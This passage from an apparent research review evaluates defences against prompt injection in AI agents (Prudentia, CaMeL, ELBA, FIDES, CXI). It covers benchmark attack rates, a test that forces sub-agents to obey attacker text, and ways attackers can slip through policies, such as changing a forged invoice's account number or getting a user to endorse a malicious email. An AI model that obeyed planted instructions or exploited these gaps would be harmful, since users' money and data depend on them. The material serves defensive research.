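Prudentia can also reduce the count by asking the user to endorse a variable's contents before it opens the variable. The contents then count as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This greatly lowers the HITL load, which is a good measure of how often an agent interrupts people but doesn't measure how much they risk each time. The single endorsement grants much more than any of the ten approvals would have. For example, a user who endorsed the forged Acme email so that the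 agent could read it would also make the account ending in 9914 trusted for every later step.

None of these AgentDojo runs contained an attack. The researchers assume that a person would approve whatever a harmless task needs and refuse any call that came from a planted instruction, so the figure of zero successful attacks follows from that assumption and was not measured.

The researchers tested Prudentia against attacks on WASP, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser. It has 84 cases on imitations of GitLab and Reddit, and in each one the user only wants to post a comment or upvote a post. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent at all, even if the attacker did not achieve their final goal. Across four models from GPT-4o to o4-mini, attacks on the basic agent succeeded in 14.6% to 29.2% of the GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of the Reddit cases.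 None succeeded against Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model. The tasks suit Prudentia unusually well because an agent can upvote a post without reading it, whereas an agent paying an invoice has to read it to know what to pay.

The extra planning makes each task more expensive. With GPT-4o, a banking task cost an average of 0.38 US cents with the basic planner and labels, 1.54 cents with FIDES and 3.86 cents with Prudentia. Across the four environments, Prudentia cost about four to ten times as much as the basic planner. The researchers had not tried to reduce Prudentia's cost, and they give no costs for GPT-5. Even the highest cost per task in any environment, six cents, is probably less than the value of the time a person spends on one approval.

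### CaMeL and ELBA with newer models

In Choi and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's strict mode stopped every false record but failed most ordinary tasks. Zhou and colleagues later reran CaMeL alongside their own system, ELBA, in the Slack environment only, as part of work on language-based control that first appeared in May 2026. The table shows how many of the 21 user tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

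| Model | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | CaMeL, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

With policies on, ELBA completed up to twice as many tasks as CaMeL, probably because it can read a message before it plans the next step. But the sample is only 21 tasks, and for Opus 4.8 the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points in CaMeL's favour to 34 in ELBA's. The attack runs give narrower intervals, all in ELBA's favour, although they repeat the same 21 tasks with different planted text. ELBA's policies also follow a new rule its creators wrote for it, so part of the advantage may come from the policies rather than the architecture.

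Every model resisted all 105 attacks in all three wordings, under both systems, even with the policies off. A result of zero successful attacks on this test no longer shows that a label check had any effect, because the model would have ignored the planted text anyway.

In a more informative test, Zhou and colleagues forced sub-agents to obey by replacing their prompts with the attacker's text. They ran all 105 pairs seven times, for 735 runs per model and setting.

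| Model | Attacks that succeeded, policies off | Tasks completed, policies off | Attacks that succeeded, policies on | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.2% | 71.2% | 0% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.4% | 75.8% | 0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.5% | 75.9% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5% | 67.2% | 0% | 40.0% |

The experiment tested whether the policies contain the damage after a model falls for an attack, and they did. The software made the models fall for the attack, so the first column does not estimate how often they would otherwise do so. AgentDojo's scoring counted 29 of the 2,940 protected runs as successful attacks because the agent had opened the attacker's web address. The researchers read all 29 and found that no data had leaked. Of the AgentDojo results here, this is the best evidence for checking labels outside the model, because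 it does not depend on the model's resistance to attacks. The policies also reduced task completion by 23 to 33 points.

A provenance rule need not require more model calls or input tokens when a reliable source exists. In a separate test without attackers, agents using Sonnet 5 compiled bibliographies on 100 computer-science topics. An ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 entries. ELBA could write only records that came from the DBLP database and made no such mistakes in 925 entries. These error counts do not include missing entries. The ordinary agent also made about four times as many model calls and used 65 times as many input tokens, since it had to read search results that ELBA's programs handled as data.

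### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Santos-Grueiro published the tests of CXI in July 2026. CXI checks the authority behind each protected field, the exact effect of a call and the call itself. In 400 runs of a coding agent in sandboxed repositories, it allowed no action that lacked one of these authorisations, and 231 runs (58%) completed their task safely. The other runs failed for different reasons:

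| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safe completion | 231 |
| The software could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| No authorisation for the proposed effect | 61 |
| The change went through but did not complete the task | 35 |

This breakdown is more useful than a single completion rate. At most 61 of the 169 failures came from refusals, and some of those refusals may have been correct, so much of the remaining work is getting the model to produce valid, competent changes.

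A smaller audit supports that interpretation. In 40 representative tasks, CXI allowed every action the tasks needed, but only 29 of the tasks passed all their quality checks without human review. The other 11 had ordinary defects, such as a missing test.

CXI's AgentDojo tests included 720 runs, of which 199 were completed safely. These totals combine six defence settings, so the overall rate of 28% is not CXI's completion rate. In the settings that checked exact effects, the software authorised 204 actions and recorded no violations.

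CXI's tests also measured what models propose before any check. Given a choice between an authorised action and one that used raw untrusted text, open-weight models chose the untrusted value in 196 of 300 cases. Explaining the rule in the prompt reduced this to 67. A group of commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose it in 85 of 400 cases, and in none when the prompt explained the rule. The software blocked every unauthorised choice. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the tests were artificial and offered the untrusted value to the model directly. They do suggest that explaining the rule is worthwhile but, for some models, far from enough.

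On open models, building the masks that hide untrusted text took about 0.16 milliseconds per case. With commercial models, CXI splits each task between a reading step and a writing step. Complete AgentDojo requests took 9 to 15 seconds with this setup, but these totals do not show how much of the delay CXI added.

### Figures that cannot be compared

On Slack tasks with policies on, FIDES with GPT-4o and ELBA with Opus 4.7 both completed 47.6%. The match is a coincidence, since the models are more than a year apart, the policies differ, and one figure is an average of five runs while the other is 10 tasks out of 21. Neither result shows how FIDES would perform with Opus 4.7, though it may well complete more tasks with that model, given how much it improved with o1.

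Slack results are not representative of the whole benchmark because Slack has an unusually large share of data-dependent tasks. CaMeL and ELBA would probably complete a larger share of the other tasks.

Prudentia's 80.0% with GPT-5 assumes unlimited approvals, so its TCR@0 of 72.7% is the better figure to compare with FIDES's completion rates, although the models still differ. The results for FIDES with GPT-4o can be compared across papers. Kolluri and colleagues used the same policies and much of the same code as the previous year's tests, and measured a TCR@0 of 50.3%, very close to the earlier average of 50.0%.

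The zeros differ even more than the percentages.

| Test | What the zero counts |
|---|---|
| FIDES on AgentDojo | Attacks that broke the policy, leaving out goals that the policy allows |
| Prudentia on AgentDojo | Nothing measured: the researchers assume that a person refuses every planted action |
| Prudentia on WASP | Cases in which an attack diverted the agent |
| ELBA with forced obedience | Attacker's goals achieved, after a review of 29 disputed runs |
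| CXI | Executed actions that lacked an authorisation the policy requires |

### Labels taken from the answer key

AgentDojo does not include labels for which data is trustworthy, so Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one injection task targeted it. They chose this rule to get a clear baseline, and Kolluri and colleagues adopted the same security policies. Under this rule, every attack entered through a field already labelled untrusted. The tests therefore show whether FIDES carries and checks labels correctly, but not whether a company's operator, who cannot know future attacks, would assign them correctly.

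In the banking environment, transaction amounts counted as trusted, presumably because no attack in the benchmark used them. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount. In one task, the agent changed the user's password because a transaction looked suspiciously large. An outsider could have caused that change by making a large transfer. The policy would have refused the change if amounts had been labeled untrusted. The scoring recorded a completed task and no violation.

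Choi and colleagues found a propagation bug in CaMeL that dropped labels. With the bug, turning the policies on stopped hardly any additional attacks.

### A policy that holds can still be wrong

When ordinary code enforces a policy, running more attacks adds little evidence, because if the code is correct, later attacks fail for the same reason as the first. These tests are good at finding programming errors, but they cannot show that the policy forbids the right things.

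For example, the payment rule in the FIDES tests checks only the decision to pay. The planted instructions in AgentDojo ask for additional tool calls, which this rule blocks, so the tests never test whether an attacker can change the account number. The forged Acme invoice would have been paid without violating the policy, and the attack count would have stayed at zero. Santos-Grueiro makes the same distinction for CXI, which guarantees that an action matches its authorisation but not that the code granting the authorisation was strict enough.

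Attackers who adapt would look for these gaps. Most published work on adaptive attacks concerns defences that try to detect or resist planted text. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Milad Nasr and others that bypassed a combination of two such defences every time and found twelve more nearly as easy to defeat. Those results do not carry over directly to FIDES, because cleverer wording does not change a label. An attacker would do better to read the FIDES policy and choose a goal that it permits. In the Slack tests, an agent with an untrusted context could still post a message without a web link if everyone in the channel was allowed to read the content. An attacker could use that to tell the accounts team, in the agent's name, that Acme has a new account.

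The forced-obedience test covers part of this threat. It gives the attacker complete control over a sub-agent's instructions, which is more than most real attackers would get, but the attacker still pursues the same five goals AgentDojo defines for Slack. A harder test would let attackers choose their goals after reading ELBA's policies.

The autonomy results assume that whoever receives a request answers it correctly. An attacker facing Prudentia might target the user instead of the planner by writing an email that the user will want to endorse.

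All of these results come from simulated accounts and sandboxed repositories, so the completion rates depend on the mix of tasks the benchmark's designers chose. FIDES did well where the user's request already determined the steps and badly where the steps were in a file or a message. A company can classify its own requests in the same way before it installs anything. It can then label data in real work without enforcing the policy, which Microsoft's framework allows, and count the actions the policy would have blocked. Those counts would also reveal missing labels that make the policy too strict, but not missing labels that make it too lax.
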